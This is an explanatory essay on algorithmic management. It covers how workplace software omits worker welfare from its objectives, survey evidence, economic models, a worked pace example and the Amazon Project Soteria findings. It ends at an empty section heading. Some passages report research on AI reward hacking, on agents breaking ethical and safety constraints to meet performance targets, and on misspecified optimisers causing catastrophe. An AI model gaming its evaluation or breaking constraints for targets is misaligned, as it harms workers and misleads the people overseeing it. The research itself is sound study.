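# How AI systems that manage people should weigh the worker welfare their metrics leave out

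## Software that manages people, and what its metrics count

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pace, monitoring, rating, paying or dismissing. The software can be a trained AI model or a simple scheduling program with a few dozen rules. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used the term in 2015, and for some years researchers studied the practice mostly on digital labour platforms, the apps that assign rides, deliveries and small jobs. It has since spread to ordinary employment. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a study by the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found it most often in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage. *(Un)healthy algorithms?* (Lind, Hennum Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) describes Swedish warehouses where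 algorithms allocate tasks, instruct workers through headsets and continuously measure their productivity.

The objective of software that manages people is the quantity its designers or operators set it to maximise, such as profit or items picked per hour. Omitted welfare is any part of a worker's wellbeing that the objective does not count, such as health, rest, income security, autonomy or dignity. Welfare can be omitted without ill will, since a warehouse manager may care a lot about workers' back injuries and still buy software that doesn't count them.

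Algorithmic management does not have to make work worse. Lind and colleagues mention evidence that some workers think algorithms allocate tasks more fairly than humans do, and safety specialists think such systems could help detect burnout early. But a systematic review that Lind and colleagues cite found that employers use them mainly to control workers rather than to support them.

### From assigning work to ending it

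The first function is assigning people to tasks, routes, customers or shifts. The usual metric is the cost or time of completing the whole batch, measured as distance travelled, for example, or as paid hours compared with forecast demand. A scheduling program can save wages by cutting a quiet shift short. Its formula counts the wage but not the childcare the worker has already paid for, or the sleep lost between a late closing and an early opening.

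The software also sets a pace, as a target time per task or a number of units per hour. Such a target leaves out fatigue, wear on the joints and the minutes a person spends helping a colleague. It can also leave out some of the work, such as time spent checking AI output, which adds nothing to a count of finished units. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes staff faster, even where the staff spend much of their time checking and correcting what the AI produced.

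Monitoring supplies the data that the rest of the management software uses. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD policy brief, lists seven things that firms monitor by software: completion of activities, work time, work speed, the content or tone of conversations, location, fatigue or alertness, and health and safety. The typical metric is the share of paid time in which the worker is visibly active, which leaves out privacy, autonomy and the value of a pause. The last two items on the OECD's list concern welfare, so a firm may record part of its workers' wellbeing and still omit it from its objective. For example, a sensor in a lorry cab can detect that the driver is tired, but if the dispatch program does not take that reading as an input, it will plan the next route as if the driver were fresh.

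Rating turns the records into a score, based on customer stars, error counts or a place on a leaderboard. The score usually omits circumstances such as a jammed conveyor or a caller who was already furious when the call began. In doing so, it also omits the worker's dignity, meaning their ability to understand a judgement and respond to it.

When software sets pay through piece rates, bonuses or a price for each job, its metric tends to be labour cost per unit of output. That metric leaves out income security, since it is the same for two pay schemes with the same average cost, even if one pays a steady wage and the other pays well one week and badly the next. Pay also affects physical safety. Lind and colleagues class piece rates as "reward pressure", which encourages people to put productivity ahead of their own safety.

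The last function is discipline. The software compares a worker's rate, score or absences with a threshold and issues a warning, recommends a sanction or, in some firms, fires the worker. The metric records the shortfall but not the reason for it or what losing the job would do to the worker. Firms automate this function more reluctantly than most: across the OECD's six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, while 23% used it to reward good performance.

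In practice, these functions use one another's output, so an omission at one stage carries through to the rest. Suppose a monitoring tool logs a rest break as idle time. The idle time lowers the worker's rating, the rating decides who gets first pick of the shifts, and a few low ratings in a row trigger a warning, although nobody chose to penalise rest. Research repeatedly finds harms consistent with this pattern. In *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 for a partnership of European occupational safety institutes. They found heavier workloads, tighter time pressure, less control over one's own work and less contact with colleagues, as well as stress, burnout, anxiety, depression, fatigue and accidents.

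### Coded objectives and instructions in words

Software that manages people ranges from simple rule-based applications to self-learning AI. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a Eurofound literature review, covers both because both affect working conditions. For the question of welfare, though, it is more useful to classify these systems by the form their objective takes than by the technology they use.

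Most systems in use today are fixed optimisers and scoring tools with a coded objective. An optimiser consists of a set of possible choices (who works when, who picks which item), a formula that gives each combination of choices a value, and a procedure that searches for the combination with the highest value. A scoring tool is simpler. It produces one number per worker, either by multiplying each recorded quantity by a weight and adding up the results, or by using a model trained on past records to do something similar. In either case, an engineer with access to the code or the model can find out what counts. A quantity missing from the formula has no effect on the result unless it is correlated with something in the formula. An optimiser that counts only cost and output will therefore give the same value to two rosters that match on both, even if only one leaves workers enough time to sleep.

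A language-model supervisor is an AI agent built on a large language model (the kind of system behind AI chatbots) that directs human workers through messages, schedules and written rules. It follows instructions in words, such as to run a shop at a profit and treat the staff decently, and AI agents have already run a few shops under instructions like these. Nobody has written down how much profit the agent should give up to treat staff decently. The model's training and its other instructions determine that case by case, and the answer may change with the wording of a request. The agent may therefore give some weight to a worker's rest, perhaps even generous weight, whereas a coded formula often gives it none. But an operator can learn what that weight is only by watching what the agent does in many situations.

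A firm might also use both kinds of software together. If an optimiser builds the roster and a language model writes the message announcing it, the optimiser's coded objective still determines the worker's schedule, however friendly the message is.

Language models have so far entered workplaces mainly as tools for staff. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* describes a survey of over 70,000 workers in all EU member states in 2024 and 2025. Nearly a third used AI chatbots at work, most commonly for writing and translation. Nearly all the evidence on software that manages people is therefore about optimisers and scoring tools.

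### How common it is

Estimates run from about a tenth of workers to nine tenths of firms, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

The highest figures come from an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, published in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, February 2025). In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, called the rates alarming. The rates depend heavily on the definition, as the OECD notes. A firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of 15 kinds of tool,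 including software that collects data about workers without processing it. The broad definition does less to explain the depth of use in the United States, where more than three quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15.

Among the same managers, 27% of those whose firms used the tools saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. These managers had little reason to criticize their own systems, and 60% of managers also thought the software improved their decisions.

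A Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's quick opinion polls, appeared on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized EU companies and the somewhat larger "mid-caps". EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of those surveyed used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The most common use was customer service, which need not involve managing anyone, while 36% used the tools for performance monitoring and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives these as shares of the companies that already use the tools, which would mean that only about 15% of all the surveyed companies monitor performance this way (36% of 42%). The companies also described just 2% of decisions as fully automated, but that excludes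 decisions made by a supervisor who approves every recommendation on the screen.

Employees report far less algorithmic management than managers do. The Eurofound study, published on 29 October 2026, uses the answers of EU employees in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which included over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Of these employees, 19% said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. *A new world of work*, an earlier Eurofound publication based on the same survey, put the share of all workers monitored this way at 17% and called such practices "not that widespread".

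The 79% and 19% figures are compatible because a firm with one monitoring tool in one department counts as an adopter, even though most of its staff may never encounter the tool. Employees can also report only the software they know about, so their answers probably understate its reach. In some trades such software is already normal. *Computer in command* (2024), a study by the social democratic think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. Among those in sectors like warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of this software.

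Eurofound also compared the wellbeing of employees with and without such software. Those subject to it reported higher demands, especially in the amount and speed of work, and more job strain, which the study defines as demands that exceed the resources a job provides. The software's influence on the effects of strain depended on its function. Automated task allocation made no difference. Automated scheduling slightly eased the effects, at the edge of statistical significance, even though people with automated schedules were more likely to be strained in the first place. Automated monitoring made the effects worse. Strained employees under monitoring reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the strain and the monitoring would each predict alone, though the extra effect was small.

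These findings are only associations, because the survey recorded people's software and their strain at the same time. Employers may well install monitoring in jobs that were already fast and closely supervised, and exhausted people may be quicker to notice that a program is watching them. The study gives good grounds for suspecting automated monitoring more than automated scheduling, but employers cannot use it to estimate how much exhaustion would disappear if the monitoring stopped.

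### Why welfare goes uncounted

Metrics leave out welfare partly because it is hard to measure. A scanner records each item as a worker picks it, but exhaustion leaves no such record. A firm that wants one has to ask workers, who may not dare to answer honestly, or attach sensors to them. Lind and colleagues warn of "function creep", in which an employer introduces monitoring for safety and gradually uses it for other purposes. Workers therefore have reason to resist the sensors that would add fatigue to the metrics. There has also been little research. When Martín and colleagues searched a large database of scientific papers in May 2025, they found about 41,500 review articles on AI or algorithmic management, but only 42 when they added occupational health and safety to the search.

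Harm to workers also takes time to appear. An optimiser gets feedback on output within the hour, whereas a shoulder wears out over months and burnout may take longer still. By then the worker has had many schedules and perhaps several supervisors, and nobody can tell which decision caused the harm. Some of the injured will have left, which ends their records. The workers who remain are the ones who could tolerate the pace, so the data make it look safer than it was.

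The third reason, which would remain even if a firm could measure everything at once, is that much of the loss falls on others. The employer pays for some of an injury, through sick pay, insurance or hiring a replacement, but the worker bears the pain and often loses earnings, the family provides care, and a public health system may pay for the treatment. Economists call losses that fall on others externalities. A firm that maximises profit will count only its own share, and a firm that chooses to count more may lose business to a rival that does not. Privacy law does not solve this problem either, since, as Aloisi and De Stefano note, a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets.

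Better sensors and longer records would help with the first two problems but would do little about the third, where the employer may already know about the harm to workers and have no financial reason to act on it. Someone has to decide how much weight a worker's rest or health should get against output, and then find the most reliable way to make the software apply that weight.

A system could account for the worker welfare its metrics leave out in three main ways. A hard limit is a rule, such as a maximum pace or a minimum rest period, that the system may not break whatever the gain. Learned preferences are a model, fitted to workers' choices or answers, that predicts how much they mind or value each working condition. The system's objective can then include those predictions. Escalation passes a decision from the system to a human reviewer who has the power to change it.

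## What happens to welfare when an optimiser does not count it

Software that raises output often lowers the welfare it does not count, though in principle it need not. Economists explained why long before such software existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines employers who can measure only part of the work they want. A bonus for the measured part affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. For example, critics of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, or worn-out machines.

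### How a reward for one task drains another

In the simplest version of the model, a worker splits effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. The tasks are equally tiring, so only the total effort affects how tired the worker gets, and the worker will do a certain amount without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer one split over another and will follow the employer's instructions. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, moving effort to it earns more and is no more tiring, so the worker puts no effort into the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality.

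This all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks competing fully for the same effort. In a more general version, a bonus for one task moves only some of the effort away from the other, and if doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus increases effort on both.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer wants the unmeasured task done and loses when workers neglect it. When the unmeasured task protects worker welfare, most of the loss falls on the worker. But rewarding only the measured task still encourages neglect of the unmeasured one. A picker on piece rates has a reason to skip careful lifting, and the same incentive applies to a program whose objective rewards only picks.

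Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers want, drives the agent's behaviour. A dimension outside the evaluation keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, while every dimension inside it keeps a larger share. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into the omitted dimensions than it ideally should, and usually less.

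A coded optimiser is the limiting case, with λ equal to 1, and a language-model supervisor could have any lower value. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents under pressure to meet performance targets broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on which of 12 language models they used.

Wang and Huang also show why the problem grows as software takes on more functions. They assume that a fixed share of the pairs of tools an agent uses can fail in ways that neither tool would alone. The number of things to check then grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of quality that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. Software that assigns, paces, monitors, rates, pays and disciplines workers already has 15 pairs of functions.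 A firm could test its monitoring and its rating separately, find both accurate, and still miss that a logged rest break lowers a worker's rating.

### How far omitted welfare can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how low a quantity can fall when an objective omits it. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes that a person always wants more of, such as output, rest and safety in a warehouse. The attributes draw on shared resources, which limits how much of them the world can have at once. Each attribute also has a minimum level. An optimiser changes the world step by step to raise an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and stops when it can raise that objective no further.

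Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process had settled with rest still above its floor. A small cut in rest would free up some of the shared resource, which the optimiser could use to produce slightly more output. The score would rise, so the process could not have settled.

In a warehouse the most obvious shared resource is time. A worker who picks 200 items an hour has 18 seconds for each one. At 300 an hour that falls to 12 seconds, and at 400 to nine. Those seconds also have to cover walking, lifting properly and catching one's breath.

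Letting an omitted attribute fall to its floor is not necessarily disastrous, since the floor may be high or the gains elsewhere large. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. One is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of the others. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of loss, a low enough floor then guarantees that the optimiser will eventually cause it, whichever attributes the designers chose to count.

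Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, diversity and wellbeing fall to zero while revenue and engagement end up at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. The website starts out with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, so the total rises for a while before it falls, and an operator who checked early would conclude that the system was working.

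Much of the software that assigns work leaves welfare out of its objective. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), a study of analysts in financial services, describes the lack of explicit optimisation for wellbeing as a key gap in existing models for allocating and scheduling tasks. The study's own algorithm scores each allocation on both throughput and wellbeing, so the omission is not technically necessary.

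Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that do not require a complete objective. The optimiser can keep the omitted attributes at their starting level, which is close to a hard limit. Or people can watch the results and keep changing the objective, which works only if the software changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise note that employers rely on constraints when they cannot measure performance well enough to reward it.

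### The pace example

A small calculation, using only fictional figures, illustrates how much depends on the weight an objective gives to harm.

A warehouse program sets the pace for a picker. The base pace is 200 picks an hour and the ceiling is 400. Each extra pick an hour earns the firm $1 a shift, so a pace of r earns it r − 200 dollars. The harm to the worker, in exhaustion and risk of injury, is worth 0.005 × (r − 200)² dollars a shift. Because of the square, doubling the extra pace quadruples the harm. The program gives harm a weight of w and maximises

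(r − 200) − w × 0.005 × (r − 200)².

The best pace is the one at which one more pick an hour adds as much weighted harm as it earns. That pick adds about 0.01 × (r − 200) dollars of harm, which the program multiplies by w. Setting the weighted harm equal to the $1 the pick earns gives r = 200 + 100/w, or the ceiling of 400 if the formula gives a higher number.

With w = 1, the program counts harm in full and sets the pace at 300 picks an hour. The firm earns an extra $100 and the harm is $50, so the net gain is $50, the most any pace can achieve. With w = 0.5, the program sets the pace at the ceiling. The extra output is worth $200, but the harm is also $200, so the net gain is zero. Any smaller weight gives the same pace.

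For a firm that cares only about profit, w can be read as the share of the harm the firm already pays for through staff turnover, sick leave and compensation. Others bear the rest. The table shows the result per shift, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Share the firm pays (w) | Pace chosen | Extra output | Harm | Left for the firm | Borne by others | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | $100 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
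| 0.8 | 325 | $125 | $78 | $63 | $16 | $47 |
| 0.5 | 400 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 400 | $200 | $200 | $160 | $160 | $0 |
| 0 | 400 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

Small omissions do little damage here. A firm that pays for 80% of the harm sets a pace only slightly too high and loses about $3 of the possible net gain. When the firm's share, w, is between zero and 0.5, it affects who pays but not how fast anyone works. A law that raised w from 0.2 to 0.5 by increasing compensation would move $60 of cost per shift from others to the firm, but the picker would still work at 400 an hour.

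The ceiling is also the only thing that keeps the total from going negative. Without it, a firm with w = 0.2 would choose 700 picks an hour, which would earn $500 and cause $1,250 of harm. As w approached zero, the loss would grow without limit, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem. No real picker could work that fast, but a worker may not stay healthy even at the fastest pace they can physically manage.

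A more powerful optimiser makes matters worse when the objective is incomplete. Suppose w is zero and the program is too crude to achieve more than 300 picks an hour. It produces a net gain of $50, while a better program that reaches 400 produces no net gain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar for highly capable AI in complex environments. Under their conditions, a capable enough system with a fixed, misspecified goal causes a catastrophe, while a system with suitably limited capabilities does something valuable. A warehouse is much simpler than the environments they study, but a firm still cannot make up for leaving welfare out of the objective by buying better software.

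### How much of the harm employers already pay

Profit-seeking firms have some reason to protect their workers, since injured or exhausted people take sick leave, claim compensation and quit. In the pace example, w stands for these costs. They slow a firm down only to the extent that the firm bears them, so the objection that firms will protect their workers anyway depends on how large the employer's share is.

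National estimates suggest that employers bear around a fifth of the cost of work injuries and illnesses. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the cost of new cases at £24.6 billion in 2024/25. Individuals bore £14.5 billion of this, the government £5.4 billion and employers £4.6 billion, or 19%. *Economic burden of work injuries and diseases* (Tompa, Mofidi and colleagues, 2021) estimated the employers' share in five EU countries from 2015 data. It ranged from 11% in Poland to 22% in Finland, while workers, their families and communities bore between 61% and 79%.

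The individual's share is so large because it consists mostly of pain and lost quality of life, which HSE converts into money. HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025) estimates these human costs at £12.7 billion in 2023/24. Benefits, sick pay, lower taxes and insurance payments made up for most of the lost income. Putting a lower price on pain would therefore raise employers' calculated share.

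These figures are averages, but a firm's choice of pace depends on what it would pay for the next injury, which can be very different. Of the £4.3 billion that employers bore in 2023/24, £1.6 billion was premiums for compulsory liability insurance. A premium that does not depend on a firm's own injury record adds nothing to the cost of a faster pace. The figures can also understate that cost, because estimates based on injury and illness leave out what a firm spends on replacing healthy people who quit because they dislike the pace.

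The share is probably lowest for harm that builds up slowly. HSE leaves out future illness caused by today's working conditions. In the United States, a report by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, found that as many as 97% of work-related illnesses go uncompensated, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because the link to work often emerges only after the job has ended. These figures are older, but the delay persists.

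A better version of the objection relies on wages. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer has to pay enough to make the job worth taking, so the wage has to make up for whatever burden the work puts on the worker. If workers knew what each pace would do to them and could easily change jobs, w would be close to 1. There is evidence that warehouse workers respond strongly to their conditions. *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) studied a large US company that introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour across its more than forty warehouses. Each extra dollar an hour halved the rate at which workers left.

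But workers can see a raise in their first pay packet, long before they notice a worn shoulder. Emanuel and Harrington also conclude that the company had some power to hold wages down, even in an industry where many warehouses compete for staff. The threat of quitting therefore probably protects workers better against low pay or an obviously unpleasant shift than against slow damage to their health.

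### When welfare and output rise together

The same raise also made the warehouses more productive. For each extra dollar an hour, about 5.5% of pay, absenteeism fell by 18.6% and boxes moved per hour of work rose by 5.7%. The gains fully covered the higher wages. Emanuel and Harrington compared warehouses that had to raise pay by different amounts with others that already paid $15, so a company-wide trend is unlikely to explain the result. The raise came during the pandemic, when the labour market was unusual, but a $2 raise at one warehouse a few years earlier had similar effects.

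The company did not reward individual speed, partly because it could not easily measure the quality of the work. A worker who grabs boxes quickly but knocks others out of place slows down the colleagues who have to find them. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise against a bonus in this situation.

In a warehouse like this, a program that maximised profit would raise pay even if it gave welfare no weight, provided it had data linking pay to turnover, absence and output, whereas a program that minimised the hourly wage bill would not raise pay. Emanuel and Harrington point out that managers' beliefs about the link between pay and productivity can determine the wages they set. Software is limited in a similar way because it can use only the effects that its data and objective include.

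Welfare is also safe when improving it does not reduce output. Storing heavy goods at waist height instead of on the floor reduces strain on the picker's back and saves a few seconds per item, so an optimiser that counts only speed would choose it too. The theory predicts no harm if welfare and output rise together over the whole range of choices open to the software. If further gains in output start to lower welfare somewhere in that range, the software will go past that point.

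The pace example shows how this can happen even if fatigue is bad for business. Suppose tired pickers make mistakes that cost the firm 0.005 × (r − 200)² dollars a shift, equal to the dollar value of the harm to the worker. A firm that pays for the mistakes but not for the harm will set the pace at 300 picks an hour instead of 400. It earns $50 a shift after paying for mistakes, but the worker suffers $50 of harm, so the net gain is zero. At 250 picks an hour, the firm would earn only $37.50, but the harm would fall to $12.50, leaving a net gain of $25.

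## Pace and injury in warehouses

The pace example used invented figures, but Amazon has studied the same trade-off with real ones. The company employs over 740,000 people in more than 1,000 US warehouses. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) describes in detail how Amazon sets their pace and what it knows about the effects. The majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The workers came forward themselves, so their accounts can't show how common a problem is. Amazon's internal studies are better evidence, although the committee received only some of them.

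### From a scan to a warning

Amazon measures warehouse workers' speed through barcode scans. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes the system from the workers' side, based on two years of research in three of their online communities and interviews with 16 of them. A worker scans a badge to log in, then scans each item and the shelf or bin it comes from or goes into. The software therefore records who handled which item, where and when.

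The system uses these records to compute a rate (items handled per hour) and "takt time" (the average number of seconds between scans). It also adds up idle time, when a worker is logged in but inactive or has logged out without an accepted reason. Clearing empty containers or training a colleague produces no scans, so this work may look like idleness unless someone enters it by hand.

Workers told the Senate staff that in warehouses with robots, Amazon expected them to shelve up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. For packing small items with a machine that seals envelopes, the expected rate was up to 600 an hour. At 600, a worker packs one item every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, it said its expectations depend on what workers at a site are achieving in a given week, adjusted for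 factors such as the season. The denial matters legally because four US states had by then passed laws requiring warehouses to disclose quotas.

Each week Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may get a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is rare. In 2020 only people working at half the expected rate or less got warnings, and the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied. Without it, the ranking would always put someone at risk. If everyone worked 10% faster, the same people would be more tired and still in the slowest 5%.

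Idle time can lead to a separate warning. In December 2023, a worker in Washington state explained that 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon could account for injury at each of these steps. It could cap the expected rate at the number of repetitions a worker's back can tolerate. Its ergonomics policy already has a chart that rates musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves) as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of the shift. The rate could reflect both the number and weight of items, idle time could exclude needed rest, and the ranking could leave out people recovering from an injury. The system the Senate HELP Committee describes does none of this. One worker who returned after a work injury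 was taking painkillers every few hours, and managers still brought up the worker's slow pace several times.

Amazon considers injury when it decides where workers should reach. It says its algorithms direct people to pick and store products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. Unlike a slower pace of work, this doesn't have to reduce output.

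### How often workers get hurt

US employers must report injuries to OSHA if they lead to death, loss of consciousness, time off, restricted or different duties, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The injury rate is the number of these cases per 100 full-time workers a year, calculated by multiplying the cases by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked. The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's rate from its filings and compared it with government averages for large warehouses.

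| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with over 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because the warehouses it includes have 1,400 workers on average. But in 2023 Amazon ran 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of this size and employed nearly 80% of their workers, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own injury rate. The rate for US warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. This comparison is probably too harsh, since large warehouses tend to have higher injury rates whoever runs them. A fairer one would use only the 87 large warehouses that other companies ran. Even that would not show that pace was responsible, because companies also differ in their goods,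 equipment and staff turnover.

Surveys can pick up injuries that never reach the official records. For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 current front-line workers from 451 Amazon facilities in 42 states. They recruited respondents through targeted Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match Amazon's workforce by gender, race and ethnicity. Overall, 41% said they had been injured on the job at Amazon, as did 51% of those with more than three years at the company. Over the previous month, 69% had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the work, and 52% felt burned out.

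Of workers who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, 53% reported an injury and 78% reported burnout, compared with 26% and 15% of those who never felt it. Amazon's workers also reported closer monitoring than others in the industry, with 77% saying the technology could tell most or all of the time if they weren't actively working, compared with 47% in a separate survey of warehouse workers generally. Of the Amazon workers who said the job had harmed their physical health, 40% linked the harm to monitoring.

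This was a single survey, so it can't establish whether pressure came before injury. Someone with a bad knee will find the same rate harder to meet, and so may feel more pressure. The answers were also more mixed than the headline figures suggest, with 61% saying they could meet their rate without risking their health or safety.

The 41% covers a worker's whole time at Amazon, so it can't be compared with the official annual rate. Among workers with up to a year at the company, 31.6% said they had been injured, which Gutelius and Pinto compare with Amazon's own figure of 6.7 per 100 workers for 2022. Some of the gap arises because the survey asked about any injury, while OSHA excludes those that need only first aid, but Gutelius and Pinto doubt that this explains most of it. About a third of the injured workers had not reported their injury, and a quarter of that group feared negative consequences.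 Of those who went to Amazon's in-house clinics, 22% said staff discouraged them from seeing an outside doctor, whose treatment could have made the injury reportable. Amazon denies that the clinics hide injuries and notes that an OSHA investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

Self-selection could also have raised the survey's figure. Workers with a painful experience may be more willing to answer 98 questions, and weighting by gender and race doesn't correct for that. But the figures omit people who had already quit because of an injury. The official rate probably understates total harm, but the survey can't show by how much.

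### Project Soteria

Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020 to explain an unexpected drop in injuries. In the first months of the pandemic, the total injury rate in its warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. The company had just stopped monitoring work rates, paused warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the Soteria team examined 42 variables, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

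The factors most strongly correlated with injury included the number of orders at a site, a worker's rate and the total weight they lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed, which the team thought was due to stress and fear of dismissal. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

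The team asked Amazon to keep speed warnings paused while the research continued, and apparently also to test more flexible time off at selected sites. Senior leaders rejected both ideas. They wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. When Amazon resumed the warnings in October 2020, it followed the team's suggestion to apply them to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but it later returned to 5%.

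Soteria then looked for the highest rate that would not increase injuries. This is a different goal from reducing them, because it can be met while injuries stay at their current level. For pickers in robotic warehouses, that rate was 341 items an hour, up from 282, but only if Amazon made seven other changes. These included full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off, and many more disciplinary warnings, even though the same document had linked such warnings to a higher risk of injury. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

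In 2021 the team ran a trial of about three months at one warehouse, moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. The average rate dropped from 300 to 260 picks an hour at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. One short trial at a single site is weak evidence, but it suggests that the conflict between output and safety may be smaller than it first appears. Amazon has since said publicly that it uses some job rotation.

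The dispute over Soteria's methods began in 2022, when the team again linked speed to injury. It proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought the next set of shelves to a worker. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injury. It found that workers averaging 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those averaging 100, and suggested that some workers are both slower and more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty". On Core AI's advice, Amazon did not go ahead with the trial of slower robots. It instead tested more frequent safety meetings for recent hires and concluded that these reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

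Neither team had the data to settle whether a faster pace causes more injuries. The pause in speed warnings coincided with a pandemic that changed staffing, demand and perhaps people's willingness to report injuries, so Soteria may have credited the pause with effects that had other causes. Core AI compared speed and injury on the same day and could not follow individuals over time. A picker who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and then reported it would therefore count as a slow worker who got hurt. Core AI also had no data on target rates, and acknowledged that high targets might make people rush and raise the number of injuries per item. Slowing the robots at some sites and not at others could have helped separate these explanations.

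Amazon calls Soteria inaccurate and outdated and says it never used the analysis. It also points to a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and vacated the safety regulator's citations against the company. The judge ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling seriously weakens the claim that Amazon's pace causes injuries, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe. Core AI's criticism came too late to explain why Amazon rejected the first proposals in 2020, and the documents from that year give productivity as the reason.

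Amazon's broadest argument is that it delivered faster between 2019 and 2023 while its reportable injury rate fell by 28%. It plausibly attributes the faster delivery to keeping products closer to customers. But if delivery can speed up without anyone picking faster, delivery times are a poor measure of pickers' pace. Nearly all of the fall in injuries happened in 2020, when Amazon paused its speed warnings for several months.

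### Project Elderwand

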